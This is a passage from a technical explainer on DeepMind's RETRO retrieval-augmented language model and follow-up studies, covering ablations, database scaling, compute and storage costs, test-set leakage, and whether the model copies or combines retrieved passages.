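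*Deep Fusion Memory* keeps this rule but changes other details of RETRO. It uses chunks of 32 tokens and predicted memories instead of passages. The last token of one chunk is still the first to use the memory based on that chunk, and the first chunk is predicted without any memory.

When RETRO writes new text, the encoder runs once after each completed chunk, and its output serves for all 64 tokens that follow.

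### How older passages keep their influence

Each position directly reads the passages of only one chunk. The formula at the start of this section lists the passages of all earlier chunks because the older ones can still influence the prediction through self-attention. In the 12-token example, positions 4 to 7 might take in information from chunk 1's passages in layer 9. In layer 10, position 12 can then get that information from positions 4 to 7 through self-attention, so the prediction of token 13 can depend on a passage fetched for chunk 1. In a full sequence, a token in chunk 32 can depend on passages fetched for chunk 1, almost 2,000 tokens back.

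This indirect route saves a lot of computation. If every position read the passages of all earlier chunks, one cross-attention operation over 2,048 tokens would compare about 8.1 million pairs of text and passage tokens, assuming two passages per chunk. Chunked cross-attention compares about half a million. However, a position in chunk 3 can't read the passages of chunk 1 directly. It can use only the information that the positions in between extracted from them.

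Within a RETRO layer, self-attention comes before cross-attention, so information that one position takes from a passage can't reach other positions until the next layer. In the 12-layer models, the last cross-attention step is in layer 12 and no self-attention follows, so whatever a position takes from a passage there can affect only the next token it predicts. The encoder doesn't pass on information from older passages either, because it gets its chunk vectors from a point in the network before any retrieved text comes in.

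A sample from Borgeaud and colleagues may show the indirect route. The prompt was "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build". One of the two passages fetched with it compares beavers' broad tails to rudders for steering. Two chunks later, the model wrote that beavers use their flat tails to steer when they swim. The passages printed for the chunk just before that sentence describe the tails only as shaped like an oar and used for patting down mud. The idea of steering could have come from the older passage through self-attention. But many texts about beavers mention it, so it could also have come from the weights, and the sample alone isn't enough to tell which.

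### Retrieval on and retrieval off

To find out what the passages contribute, researchers run the same trained model with and without them. Without them, the program skips the cross-attention layers, and RETRO becomes an ordinary transformer. This is possible because cross-attention only adds something to a vector, which otherwise goes on to the next step unchanged. The model also gets some training without passages, since the first 63 positions of every training sequence have none.

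In the beaver example, the model without retrieval wrote that beavers build dams to create ponds, then moved on to frogs, golden retrievers, kangaroos and meerkats. With retrieval, it wrote only about beavers for the whole sample.

The comparison also works for single tokens. Norlund and colleagues subtract one loss from the other:

ΔL = loss with retrieval off − loss with retrieval on = log(p_on / p_off)

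Here p_on and p_off are the probabilities that the model gives the true next token with retrieval on and off. ΔL is positive where the passages helped and negative where they hurt. If the probability of "1887" rises from 0.02 to 0.53, as in the example above, ΔL is 4.7 bits. In a separate RETRO implementation, modelled on DeepMind's version with 425 million parameters, the average loss was 11% lower with retrieval on.

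Comparing a model with retrieval on and off could overstate how useful the passages are if training with them made the rest of the network worse, because the model would then do badly with retrieval off. Borgeaud and colleagues checked this by training plain transformers of similar size, and RETRO with retrieval off did nearly as well. Norlund and colleagues lacked the resources to train a separate plain model, so they relied on that result.

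The effect of retrieval is easiest to isolate when RETRO starts from an existing language model. Borgeaud and colleagues froze the weights of trained transformers and trained only the added encoder and cross-attention layers, so switching retrieval off restores exactly the original model. When they trained all the weights instead, predictions with retrieval off got worse.

In NVIDIA's 48-billion-parameter version, Wang and colleagues multiply the output of each cross-attention step by a gate of 1 or 0, which switches the step on or off. They set the gate to 1 while training the model on ordinary text. They set it to 0 while training the model to follow instructions, because they had no suitable passages for many of the examples. This also froze the encoder and the cross-attention weights, because training adjusts only weights that affect the output.

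Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann trained one version of RETRO with all passages replaced by zeros. They point out that this differs from a plain transformer because the model still uses the additional RETRO parameters. The additional layers still run and can alter the vectors, even though the passages contain no information. Results labelled "off" in different papers may therefore come from different set-ups.

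### Which parts of the design matter

Borgeaud and colleagues ran ablations, training versions of a 247-million-parameter RETRO with individual components removed or changed to measure how much each contributed. Retrieval as a whole reduced the loss on C4 by 0.165 bits per byte. If a token averages four bytes, this is 0.66 bits per token, which means the passages multiplied the probability of the correct token by about 1.6 on average (geometric mean).

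One of these tests compared neighbours with continuations and showed that the useful text is mainly in the continuation, but that the model also needs the neighbour to get the full benefit. The encoder's design suggests how the two work together. Attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so the vectors for the continuation can contain information about the neighbour. The query at a position in the main network can contain information about the current chunk. When cross-attention multiplies the two, the score can reflect how well the neighbour and chunk agree, and the layer can rely more on the continuation when they agree closely.

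Most changes to the network itself made little difference. The last column of the table gives the share of the 0.165 gain that each change removed.

| Version of the 247M model | Bits per byte | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.822 | – |
| Encoder receives nothing from the chunk | 0.829 | 4% |
| Cross-attention without position information | 0.826 | 2% |
| Encoder with six layers instead of two | 0.821 | None |
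| Cross-attention in layer 1 only | 0.827 | 3% |
| Cross-attention in layer 6 only | 0.823 | 1% |
| Cross-attention in layer 12 only | 0.831 | 5% |
| Cross-attention in all 12 layers | 0.860 | 23% |
| Trained with one passage per chunk | 0.858 | 22% |
| Trained with four passages per chunk | 0.847 | 15% |

The paper gives one figure for each version and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a few thousandths may be partly due to chance. The gaps between the neighbours-only, continuations-only and complete versions are far larger.

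Conditioning the encoder on the chunk lowers the loss by 0.007 bits per byte, which is 4% of the gain. It is also the most intricate part of the design, because it forces the two networks to run in step. The main network can apparently do most of the matching between chunk and passage through its own queries. Deepening the encoder to six layers isn't worthwhile either, since it lowered the loss by about 0.15% and lengthened training by 20%. Wang and colleagues also found no benefit from more encoder layers in preliminary tests for their much larger model, and kept two.

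The result for layer 12 is the most informative because the passages enter so late. No self-attention follows, so passages fetched for earlier chunks can't influence a token, and only one feed-forward step can process the retrieved text. Yet the model kept about 95% of the gain. This suggests that, for a small model and average web text, most of the improvement comes from passages the model can use immediately to predict the next token. Little of it comes from the spread of information from older passages or from long processing of the retrieved text. Larger models or tasks that require several steps of reasoning might benefit more from the intermediate layers, but these ablations tested neither.

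More access to retrieved text during training evidently doesn't always help, and the paper doesn't explain why. Cross-attention in all 12 layers produced nearly a quarter less gain than cross-attention in three. Borgeaud and colleagues justify using every third layer as a compromise between accuracy and running time, although in their own results it was better on both. They also write that training with four passages brought no substantial improvement over two, but the score in their table is clearly worse with four.

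## How much does the memory improve prediction, and what does it cost?

In experiments from 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues found that retrieval improved predictions on every collection of text they tested, but by very different amounts. They compared RETRO models of four sizes with plain transformers trained on the same number of tokens. The largest plain transformer had 7.0 billion parameters, and the largest RETRO model had 7.5 billion.

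| Test | Plain transformer | RETRO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4), bits per byte | 0.78 | 0.66 | −15% |
| Wikipedia articles of September 2021, bits per byte | 0.65 | 0.61 | −6% |
| Summaries of articles (Curation Corpus), bits per byte | 0.52 | 0.50 | −4% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), accuracy | 69% | 73% | +4 points |

If a token averages four bytes, the gain on C4 means that retrieval multiplied the probability of the correct token by about 1.4 on average. The Wikipedia test used 23 articles that editors had added or heavily revised after the researchers collected their data, so the gain there shows that older text helps to predict new text. Retrieval helped least with summaries. The model's context already included the whole article, and a good summary contains only information from the article, so passages from other documents could help little.

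Retrieval cut the loss on C4 by 16% for the smallest model and 15% for the largest, so the paper's description of the gain as constant across model sizes is about right in relative terms. The absolute gain shrank from 0.16 to 0.12 bits per byte on C4 and from 10 to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA.

Borgeaud and colleagues also likened the gain to making a plain model about ten times larger, but in their results the factor varied with the kind of text. On C4, a RETRO with 425 million parameters (0.77) slightly beat a plain model 16 times larger, with 7.0 billion. On the new Wikipedia articles, even the 1.5-billion RETRO (0.66) fell just short of that plain model, so the factor was below five, and it was smaller still on summaries.

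### The comparison with models 25 times larger

The best-known claim about RETRO is that it performed comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 with 25 times fewer parameters. Jurassic-1, from the company AI21 Labs, had 178 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was about the same size. The test was the Pile, from which the researchers used 16 subsets. These are some of the results, in bits per byte:

| Subset | Plain 7.0B | RETRO 7.5B | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 |
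|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.645 | 0.358 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.803 | 0.400 | 1.163 | 0.890 |
| Biomedical articles | 0.588 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.771 | 0.626 | 0.698 | 0.669 |
| Patents | 0.603 | 0.583 | 0.566 | 0.537 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1.371 | 1.037 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.200 | 1.178 | 0.946 | 0.857 |

Retrieval halved the loss on code and old books, which people often copy and republish. It hardly changed the loss on mathematics exercises, where the model has to calculate the answer, or on chat logs. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the search found nothing useful for these two subsets, either because the database lacked suitable text or because the retriever missed it.

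RETRO beat GPT-3 on 13 of the 16 subsets. But the plain 7.0-billion-parameter model, which has no database, beat GPT-3 on nine, so retrieval wasn't needed to beat a model 25 times larger on those subsets. The training data is a likely explanation, since a quarter of the text that DeepMind's models trained on came from books.

The comparison with Jurassic-1 shows the memory's effect more clearly. The plain model beat Jurassic-1 on only two subsets, both of them books, and adding retrieval raised that number to ten. RETRO also beat Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, on nine subsets. These results are strong, but some of the advantage came from test text that had leaked into the database.

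Comparing models by parameter count also favored RETRO in 2021. As Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) recount in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, later research on a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and training data should grow together to make the best use of computing power. The giant models of RETRO's day had grown much faster than their training data, so a well-trained small model could come closer to their performance than the ratio of parameters suggests. Far stronger models have long since replaced all three, so the comparison is now of historical interest.

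### How the gain depends on the database

The researchers tested the same models with databases of different sizes. The scores are bits per byte on C4:

| Tokens in the database | Smallest RETRO (172M) | Largest RETRO (7.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain transformer) | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 billion | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 18 billion | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 90 billion | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 180 billion | 0.94 | 0.75 |
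| 360 billion | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 900 billion | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 1.75 trillion | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The largest model gained almost nothing from a database of 4 billion tokens, about the size of English Wikipedia. Expanding the database from 4 billion to 180 billion tokens lowered the model's loss by only 0.03, while the last expansion, which did not quite double the database, lowered it by 0.05. This is unusual in machine learning, where each doubling of a resource tends to help less than the one before.

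One explanation is that much of the benefit comes from a few very close matches. Suppose a test page closely resembles only one other page on the web. A database containing a random tenth of the web has a one-in-ten chance of including that match, so the average gain rises in proportion to the database's size. At the upper end of the table, the gain rises almost that fast. If this explanation is right, the curve should flatten once the database covers most of the web, but the experiment didn't test a database that large.

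The choice of text in the database also affects prediction. In a smaller test on Wikitext-103, RETRO reached a perplexity of 18.97 with a database of 4 billion tokens from Wikipedia, but a worse perplexity of 20.33 with 18 billion tokens sampled from all of MassiveText.

Singh and colleagues found that small databases gave most of the gain, almost the reverse of RETRO's curve. They trained language models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and placed five retrieved passages in the prompt. A database with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed. By that rule, the largest RETRO should have had most of its gain at 7.5 billion tokens, but at 9 billion it had gained only 0.01 of an eventual 0.12. But the two studies measured different things. Singh and colleagues scored answers to benchmark questions, many of them about school science, and a modest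 sample of the web may well cover such facts. RETRO had to predict whole web pages, including details that perhaps only one other page contains. The newer study also tested databases only up to 20 billion tokens, well short of the range in which RETRO gained most.

Retrieving more passages per search helped much less than searching more text. The first passage lowered the largest RETRO's score on C4 from 0.78 to 0.67. The best score was 0.65, with 30 to 40 passages, and with 100 it rose back to 0.67. The smallest model stopped improving at around ten passages. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that later passages are of lower quality. The larger model evidently handles poor passages better, even though all the models were trained with only two.

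### NVIDIA's matched comparison

In DeepMind's comparison, both models had trained on 419 billion tokens, but RETRO could also search a database of 1.75 trillion during the test. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA removed this advantage when they rebuilt RETRO. They trained it and a plain transformer, which they call GPT, on the same 330 billion tokens for the same number of steps, and limited RETRO's database to those tokens. They also tested both models on nine standard tasks, which DeepMind had not done in the original paper.

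| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Average accuracy on nine tasks | Training, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 357M | 13.18 | 50.0% | 3,600 |
| RETRO | 410M | 10.06 | 50.4% | 4,480 |
| Plain | 1.3B | 10.18 | 54.3% | 12,000 |
| RETRO | 1.5B | 8.10 | 55.0% | 13,440 |

The drop in perplexity from 10.18 to 8.10 is large. It means that the correct token received 26% more probability on average (geometric mean). Since the plain model had trained on every document in the database, access to new documents can't explain the gain. A network evidently retains only part of its training text, so retrieving that text still helps. Singh and colleagues later found the same with retrieved text in the prompt. For their larger models, searching the training data gave 72–92% of the benefit of searching documents the models hadn't trained on.

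The accuracy gain is tiny by comparison. In the middle rows of the table, the small RETRO and the larger plain model have nearly the same perplexity, yet the plain model is almost four points more accurate. Adding parameters raised accuracy by 4.3 points, while retrieval lowered perplexity by about as much but raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The two models predict text about equally well on average, but they must be good at different parts of it.

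The small average gain of 0.7 points needs some care, because nearly half of it came from three of the nine tasks (WiC, HANS and ANLI) on which both models of about 1.5 billion parameters scored roughly what guessing would give. Most of that came from WiC, where questions have two possible answers and the score rose from 47.8% to 49.8%. With 9.5 billion parameters, RETRO did worse than the plain model on five tasks and better on three. Wang and colleagues also caution that the scores vary with the wording of the prompt.

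### Why accuracy can lag behind perplexity

Because perplexity is an average, a database can lower it a great deal by improving the predictions of a minority of tokens. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) examined a kNN-LM model in which retrieval had lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but had made only 42% of the test tokens more probable. The rest had become less probable, but not by enough to cancel the gains. Three professional English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of texts written with and without retrieval, and they preferred the ones without it 51% of the time. RETRO learns to give less weight to poor passages, so its share of improved tokens may well be higher, but its average could hide a similar imbalance.

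The tokens that retrieval helps predict often matter little to benchmark scores. Retrieved passages help with names, dates, stock phrases and other text that recurs across documents, but many tasks depend on the text in the question. RACE tests comprehension of a supplied text, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Outside passages can add little to these tasks, as with the summaries in DeepMind's test. NVIDIA's researchers classed two of their nine tasks as knowledge-intensive: HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. RETRO improved scores on these in six of eight comparisons. On HellaSwag, though, the gain shrank from 4.9 points for the smallest model to 2.3 at 1.5 billion parameters and became a loss of 1.7 points at 9.5 billion. Perhaps the larger networks already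 had the useful knowledge in their weights.

A lower loss may also fail to improve multiple-choice accuracy, which depends only on how the model ranks the answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.02, and a retrieved passage on the same subject triples both. The loss on the right answer falls by 1.6 bits, but the wrong answer still ranks higher. On five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, Singh and colleagues found that smaller models gained most in the probability of the correct answer, while larger models gained most in accuracy. They concluded that which models benefit most from retrieval depends on the measure.

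Some tasks also require a model to combine facts, and a better memory doesn't supply that ability. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested kNN-LM on tasks ranging from sentiment classification to multi-step reasoning. It did well when patterns in the input were enough to determine the answer. It often failed when it had to draw a new conclusion from several pieces of information, even with perfect retrieval. This is weaker evidence about RETRO, because its layers can process the retrieved passages further.

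Retrieval can raise accuracy considerably under better conditions. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B passages from data that probably overlapped with its training set, and used a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this helped as much as training with 3.56 times the computation would have. RETRO has no reranker and searches with the most recent text, which may explain part of the difference.

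### Repetition and factual accuracy

Language models sometimes repeat the same phrase again and again. Wang and colleagues had their models continue 5,000 prompts and counted the texts that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. At around 1.5 billion parameters, this happened in 1.44% of the plain model's texts (about 72) and 0.96% of RETRO's (about 48). Averaged over four model sizes, RETRO reduced repetition by 21%. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the largest RETRO model 3.83 for fluency and the largest plain model 3.82, and the scores for relevance were just as close.

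RETRO's effect on factual accuracy depended on how the program picked each token. When it always took the most probable one, 39.9% of the plain model's texts named a person, place or other entity that was missing from the reference source, compared with 37.4% of RETRO's. The share of texts that the reference source supported rose from 12.9% to 16.7%. When the program picked tokens partly at random, as many chatbots do, both differences nearly vanished (52.4% against 52.1% for missing entities, and 2.9% against 3.1% for supported texts). These figures are for factually correct prompts, but false prompts gave the same pattern. The test also favoured RETRO, because the researchers had given it a database of Wikipedia articles and the benchmark is about facts in Wikipedia.

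On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models often answer with common falsehoods, RETRO chose the true answer 24.8% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the plain model. A database can't help with some of these questions, such as "Are all dogs dogs?"

### What the memory costs

The added encoder and cross-attention layers make DeepMind's smallest model 30% larger and its largest model 8% larger. Training also takes longer. Wang and colleagues report about 25% more GPU hours, which is accurate for their two smaller models (26% and 24%), but the increase for their 1.5-billion-parameter model was 12%.

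The small RETRO in NVIDIA's table matched the perplexity of the larger plain model with 37% of that model's training time. But for accuracy on the nine tasks, training a larger plain model would have been a better use of the same hours.

A parameter count leaves out the storage that RETRO's database needs. At two bytes per parameter, the largest RETRO's weights take up 15 gigabytes and Jurassic-1's about 356. RETRO's smaller network therefore saves some 340 gigabytes, but the index of its full database occupies 93 terabytes, more than 250 times as much. However, weights need fast, expensive GPU memory, while an index can sit in ordinary memory or on disk. Compression can also make the index much smaller. DeepMind's index uses about 3,300 bytes per chunk, whereas NVIDIA's used about 75, so searching 5.3 billion chunks took less than 400 gigabytes of memory.

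Once the index is that small, the text itself takes up most of the space. Singh and colleagues estimate that a 20-billion-token database needs about 4 gigabytes for the index and up to 80 for the text. A good retriever can also require a lot of computation. Their embedding network has 8 billion parameters, and running it once over the largest database took 24% as much computation as training their 3-billion-parameter language model. For the 30-million-parameter model, preparing the database took almost 12 times as much computation as training. RETRO's BERT is far smaller and takes less computation to run.

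Since one search serves 64 tokens, Borgeaud and colleagues call the extra work of retrieval negligible compared with that of generating the text. This holds only when searches are rare. *Towards Understanding Systems Trade-offs in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model Inference* (2024) measured a system that puts passages in the prompt of a 9-billion-parameter model. Design choices, such as how often to search again while writing, changed the total response time by a factor of nearly 100, partly because the model has to process the new passages after every search. RETRO also has to process new passages, but it uses a two-layer encoder instead of the full network.

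### Adding retrieval to a finished model

Retrieval can be added to a language model that has already been trained. Borgeaud and colleagues call this "RETROfitting". They froze their plain transformers and trained only the weights added for retrieval, which were less than 10% of the total in the largest model. This took 6 million sequences (about 12 billion tokens), or 3% of what the original training had used. The retrofitted models soon predicted better than the plain ones and came close to RETRO models trained from scratch.

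For small datasets, retrofitting can work better than training from scratch. On Wikitext-103, a RETRO trained from scratch overfitted and did worse than a plain transformer on new text. A retrofitted RETRO beat the plain transformer, and it slightly beat kNN-LM when it used Wikipedia as its database (a perplexity of 18.97 against 19.54).

DeepMind's researchers consistently got the best results with the original weights frozen, but in the *InstructRetro* project, Wang and colleagues tried both methods on a model with 823 million parameters and reached a lower perplexity when they trained all the weights. They trained for much longer than DeepMind's researchers, on 100 billion additional tokens, which may have given the rest of the network time to adapt to the retrieved passages.

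They then retrofitted models of up to 43 billion parameters this way, which brought the largest to 48 billion. Perplexity fell to about the level of plain models four times larger. The additional training explains little of the gain, because training the plain models on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval improved perplexity only slightly. The researchers had kept the test documents out of the database, so this factor of four is a more cautious estimate of the memory's benefit than DeepMind's ten, at least for perplexity. For the largest model, adding retrieval this way took only 2.58% more GPU hours than training the plain model on the same total of 1.2 trillion tokens.

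## Does the model copy its passages or combine them with what it has learned?

Two passages about other books helped RETRO predict "Publishers Weekly", the name of a magazine, in the Wikipedia article on *Great Circle*. The model copied the name in the sense that the passages contained it, but it also had to use what it had learned to infer that the article was about to cite a reviewer and that a reviewer of other books would fit.

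RETRO's results should carry over better to new text if the model can combine its passages with what it has learned, because it could then use a passage to predict words that aren't already in the database. When Borgeaud and colleagues inspected individual articles, they found that the model picked up only a single name or date from its passages in some cases, and in others reproduced whole stretches of an article because the database held a copy.

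### Test text in the database

Leakage occurs when the text used to test a model is also in its training data or its database. The clearest case for RETRO is Wikitext-103, where retrieval cut the largest model's perplexity from 10.65 to 2.22, so the correct token received 4.8 times as much probability on average (geometric mean). Even the smallest RETRO, with 172 million parameters, reached 3.32, easily beating the plain 7.0-billion-parameter model.

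Borgeaud and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They took the benchmark's validation and test articles out of their Wikipedia data, and they removed any training document whose similarity to a test document was 0.8 or higher. They measured similarity as the number of 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) that two documents share, divided by the number of different 13-grams in the two together.

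Many websites republish Wikipedia articles, however, and a slightly altered copy can score well below 0.8. Suppose a copy differs from the original in one token in every 50. Each changed token alters all 13 of the 13-grams that include it, so the two versions share only 37 of every 50 13-grams. The similarity is 37/63, or 0.59, so the copy stays in the database.

A search with the first chunk of the article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe returned web pages with the same biography. Their continuations matched the article's second chunk almost word for word, apart from formatting. The third chunk matched in the same way, and the model's loss on both chunks fell sharply.

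A larger database is more likely to contain a copy of the text being predicted. On Wikitext-103, a retrofitted RETRO had a perplexity of 20.33 when it searched 1% of MassiveText, 14.95 with 10% and 3.92 with all of it. The researchers attribute the last result partly to overlap that their filter missed.

Leakage can also help a plain transformer, which may have memorised the copy in training, but the effect is weaker. The Wikipedia articles from September 2021 largely avoid the problem because they are newer than the database. Retrieval reduced the loss by 6% on these articles and by 15% on ordinary web pages. The two kinds of text differ in other ways, so the gap isn't a direct measure of leakage.

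### DeepMind's test: leave out the overlapping chunks

To measure the effect of leakage, Borgeaud and colleagues cut the test texts into chunks of up to 64 tokens and searched the training data for the 10 nearest neighbours of each chunk. They defined the overlap, r, as the length of the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of these neighbours, divided by the length of the chunk. A 64-token chunk whose longest shared run is 16 tokens has an overlap of 0.25, and one that appears in full in the training data has an overlap of 1.

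They scored the models only on chunks with an overlap of at most α:

bits per byte at α = (total loss, in bits, on chunks with r ≤ α) / (total bytes in those chunks)

At α = 1, this is the ordinary score. The strictest setting, α = 0.125, keeps only chunks that share at most 8 consecutive tokens with their neighbours.

On C4 and Wikitext-103, both RETRO and the plain transformer did better when the test included chunks with more overlap, and RETRO improved more. But RETRO still beat the plain transformer when the test included only the chunks with the least overlap. On the Curation Corpus, whose summaries were not in the database, RETRO's small advantage was the same at every overlap limit. The researchers concluded that leakage explains only a modest fraction of the gains and that RETRO can generalise by using its weights and its database together.

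The test shows that RETRO's advantage doesn't depend on long copied stretches. It can't rule out copying on a smaller scale, because a chunk with no shared run longer than 8 tokens can still share a dozen shorter ones. In the *Great Circle* chunk, for example, the longest run shared with the retrieved passages is "Publishers Weekly wrote", followed by a comma and a quotation mark. The chunk would probably pass the filter, and the gain on the magazine's name would then count as generalisation.

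The filter also has a bias in the other direction. It removes chunks with high overlap, which include many of the chunks for which the database had closely related text. A model that combined information would also gain most on those chunks, so a smaller gain on the remaining ones doesn't prove that the rest of the gain came from copying.

### Sorting the gain token by token

Norlund and colleagues suspected that the gain on low-overlap chunks came entirely from the few tokens in them that did overlap. They tested this on their own version of RETRO, with 425 million parameters, by sorting individual tokens. They put each token in a group according to the longest run that ends with that token and also appears in one of the passages the model received. For the *Great Circle* sentence, with each word and punctuation mark counted as one token, the groups are:

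| Token to predict | Longest shared run ending there | Group |
|---|---|---|
| starred | None | 0 |
| review | review | 1 |
| , | review, | 2 |
| Publishers | Publishers | 1 |
| Weekly | Publishers Weekly | 2 |
| wrote | Publishers Weekly wrote | 3 |
| , | Publishers Weekly wrote, | 4 |
| opening quotation mark | The same run with the quotation mark | 5 |
| Shipstead | None | 0 |

With retrieval on, the loss fell steeply as the shared run grew longer. In group 5, it was only 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. Norlund and colleagues describe this as the model entering "copy mode" once the preceding words match a passage.

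The 6% figure overstates the effect of retrieval, because it compares different tokens. A shared run of five tokens is often a stock phrase, such as "at the end of the", whose last word any language model can predict. Comparing the loss on the same token with retrieval on and off gives better evidence. In every group with overlap, retrieval helped on balance, and from group 3 upwards it hardly ever hurt. In group 0, it helped with some tokens and hurt with others, and the net effect was slightly negative. The reduction in loss therefore came "almost exclusively" from overlapping tokens.

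This is strong evidence against one kind of combining, in which the model derives a word that the passages don't contain. For example, a model might use the earlier passage about the Velden clock tower, built in 1887, to work out that the tower turned one hundred in 1987. If the passages didn't include "1987", that token would be in group 0. If RETRO often made such inferences, group 0 should show a clear gain. However, probabilities add up to 1, so when the model gives more probability to words in the passages, it has to give less to other words. This loss may have hidden some of the gain from successful inferences in group 0.

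The result is less informative about how the model chooses among words that are in the passages. "Publishers" is in group 1, so the model had no matching phrase to continue and had to choose the word from the 256 tokens in its two passages using only the context. "Weekly" and "wrote" were easier because the model could continue the matching phrase. Counting all three words as overlap ignores this difference.

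The experiment was also much smaller than DeepMind's. Its database had 52 billion tokens, about 3% as many as RETRO's largest. The model trained on at most 2.3 billion tokens, compared with 419 billion for DeepMind's models. The researchers also had no separately trained plain transformer to compare it with. They argue that their conclusion should hold for larger models because the gain from retrieval hardly changed with model size in DeepMind's results. But a model with so little training has less knowledge in its weights to combine with a passage, so this experiment was more likely than DeepMind's to show only copying.

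### Searching by words instead of meaning

If RETRO gains mainly from shared words, a retriever that looks for shared words should help it more than one that looks for similar meaning. The same four researchers tested this in a second study, *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues, 2023). They first checked which property of the passages best predicted the drop in perplexity on a chunk. The number of tokens that the chunk and its passages had in common, in any order, had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the drop, compared with 0.33 for the closeness of their embeddings. Shared words were the better predictor, but they still left most of the variation unexplained.

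They then replaced the embedding search with BM25, a standard method of ranking texts by the words they share with a query. In BM25, a shared word adds to a text's score according to

rarity of the word × f / (f + k₁)

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the stored text and k₁ was 0.9 (this simplified form is for texts of average length). A rare name therefore counts for far more than "the", and a second occurrence raises a word's contribution by only about 31%. BM25 ignores word order and can't recognise synonyms.

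The researchers changed only the search and left the trained model, with about 630 million parameters, as it was.

| Retrieval | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 14.00 | 0.984 |
| Embedding search | 10.87 | 0.889 |
| Embedding search, best 1,000 results re-sorted by BM25 | 10.46 | 0.875 |
| BM25 search | 8.95 | 0.817 |

BM25 reduced perplexity by a further 18% compared with embedding search. (The paper gives 13.7% because it expresses the drop as a share of the perplexity without retrieval, 14.00.) Re-sorting the embedding results achieved only about a fifth of this improvement, because the embedding search had missed most of the passages BM25 preferred. Only 22% of BM25's top four passages were among the embedding search's top 1,000 results.

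These results are consistent with RETRO copying its passages, but they don't establish it. Two texts with the same rare names are usually about the same people, places or events, so BM25 may find more relevant passages, which would also help a model that combines them with what it has learned. BM25 also finds near-copies well, so some of the additional gain may be leakage. The researchers measured only perplexity on existing text and did not test the model's own writing or its answers to questions.

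BM25 also looks for words shared with the chunk just finished, which may not be the words needed for the next one. *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer* (2023), a study of a model that retrieves from earlier parts of a long text, found that BM25 returned the chunks most similar in wording to the query, but that these did not share more words with the chunk to be predicted. The model's gains over one without retrieval were usually larger when the search had found a chunk identified beforehand as useful, but they did not disappear when it had not. This suggests that imperfect passages can help too, although some of the gains may come from other differences between the models.

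### Overlap also teaches the model to use its passages

A model may need overlapping passages during training to learn to use passages at all. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann retrofitted a 345-million-parameter model several times, each time discarding training passages that shared more than a set number of tokens with the chunk used for the search. In the test, all the models received unfiltered passages.

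With a limit of 32 shared tokens or lower, the models learned hardly anything from retrieval, and their perplexity stayed at around 10 or above. With a limit of 38 or higher, perplexity eventually fell to about 5.6. The change was abrupt, and the models learned to rely on their passages only above a certain amount of overlap.

The models that had learned to use passages could also apply this skill to answering questions. The researchers trained the models further on instructions, then gave them questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with relevant texts as passages. The models that had learned to use passages gave about twice as many exactly correct answers as the others, although the best still answered only about 11% correctly. To find an answer in a passage, a model has to select words that fit the question, so these models had learned more from overlapping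 text than how to continue familiar phrases.

In another version, the researchers replaced one of the four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the search chunk, written by a different language model. The models then needed about 40% less training to reach their best perplexity, though their best was slightly worse than before (6.1 instead of 5.6). A paraphrase of text the model has just read contains little that it could copy into the next chunk. The paraphrase may instead have helped the network learn how passages relate to its text. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann conclude that the number of shared words is "not the full story".

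### What copying alone can achieve

kNN-LM shows how far pure copying can go, because its database can only raise the probability of tokens that followed similar stored contexts. Geng and colleagues added a database of 610 million tokens, mostly news and Wikipedia, to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It improved their perplexity on Wikipedia text. On six benchmarks of questions that require knowledge, however, it lowered the score in 17 of 18 comparisons, usually by less than a point.

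Asked which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*, the model alone correctly answered Don S. Davis. kNN-LM retrieved sentences that listed the *Stargate* cast and answered Michael Shanks, who met only the first condition. For the largest supermarket chain in the United Kingdom, the model alone correctly answered "Tesco", but kNN-LM answered "Asda" because a stored sentence had "Asda" after "supermarket giant". Asked to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the model alone correctly answered 11, but kNN-LM answered 10 after retrieving unrelated sentences that ended in numbers.

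Geng and colleagues then built databases from the benchmarks' own questions and answers, a form of deliberate leakage that ensured the correct answer was always among the neighbours.

| Benchmark | Perplexity without database | Perplexity with database | Score without database | Score with database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 46.4 |
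| HotpotQA (several facts per question) | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1 | 49.9 |

On HotpotQA, perplexity fell by a factor of 19, but the score only doubled. Copying was nearly enough when the model had to choose from a list of answers. When it had to write the answer itself, it often missed the right words because other neighbours also fitted the context.

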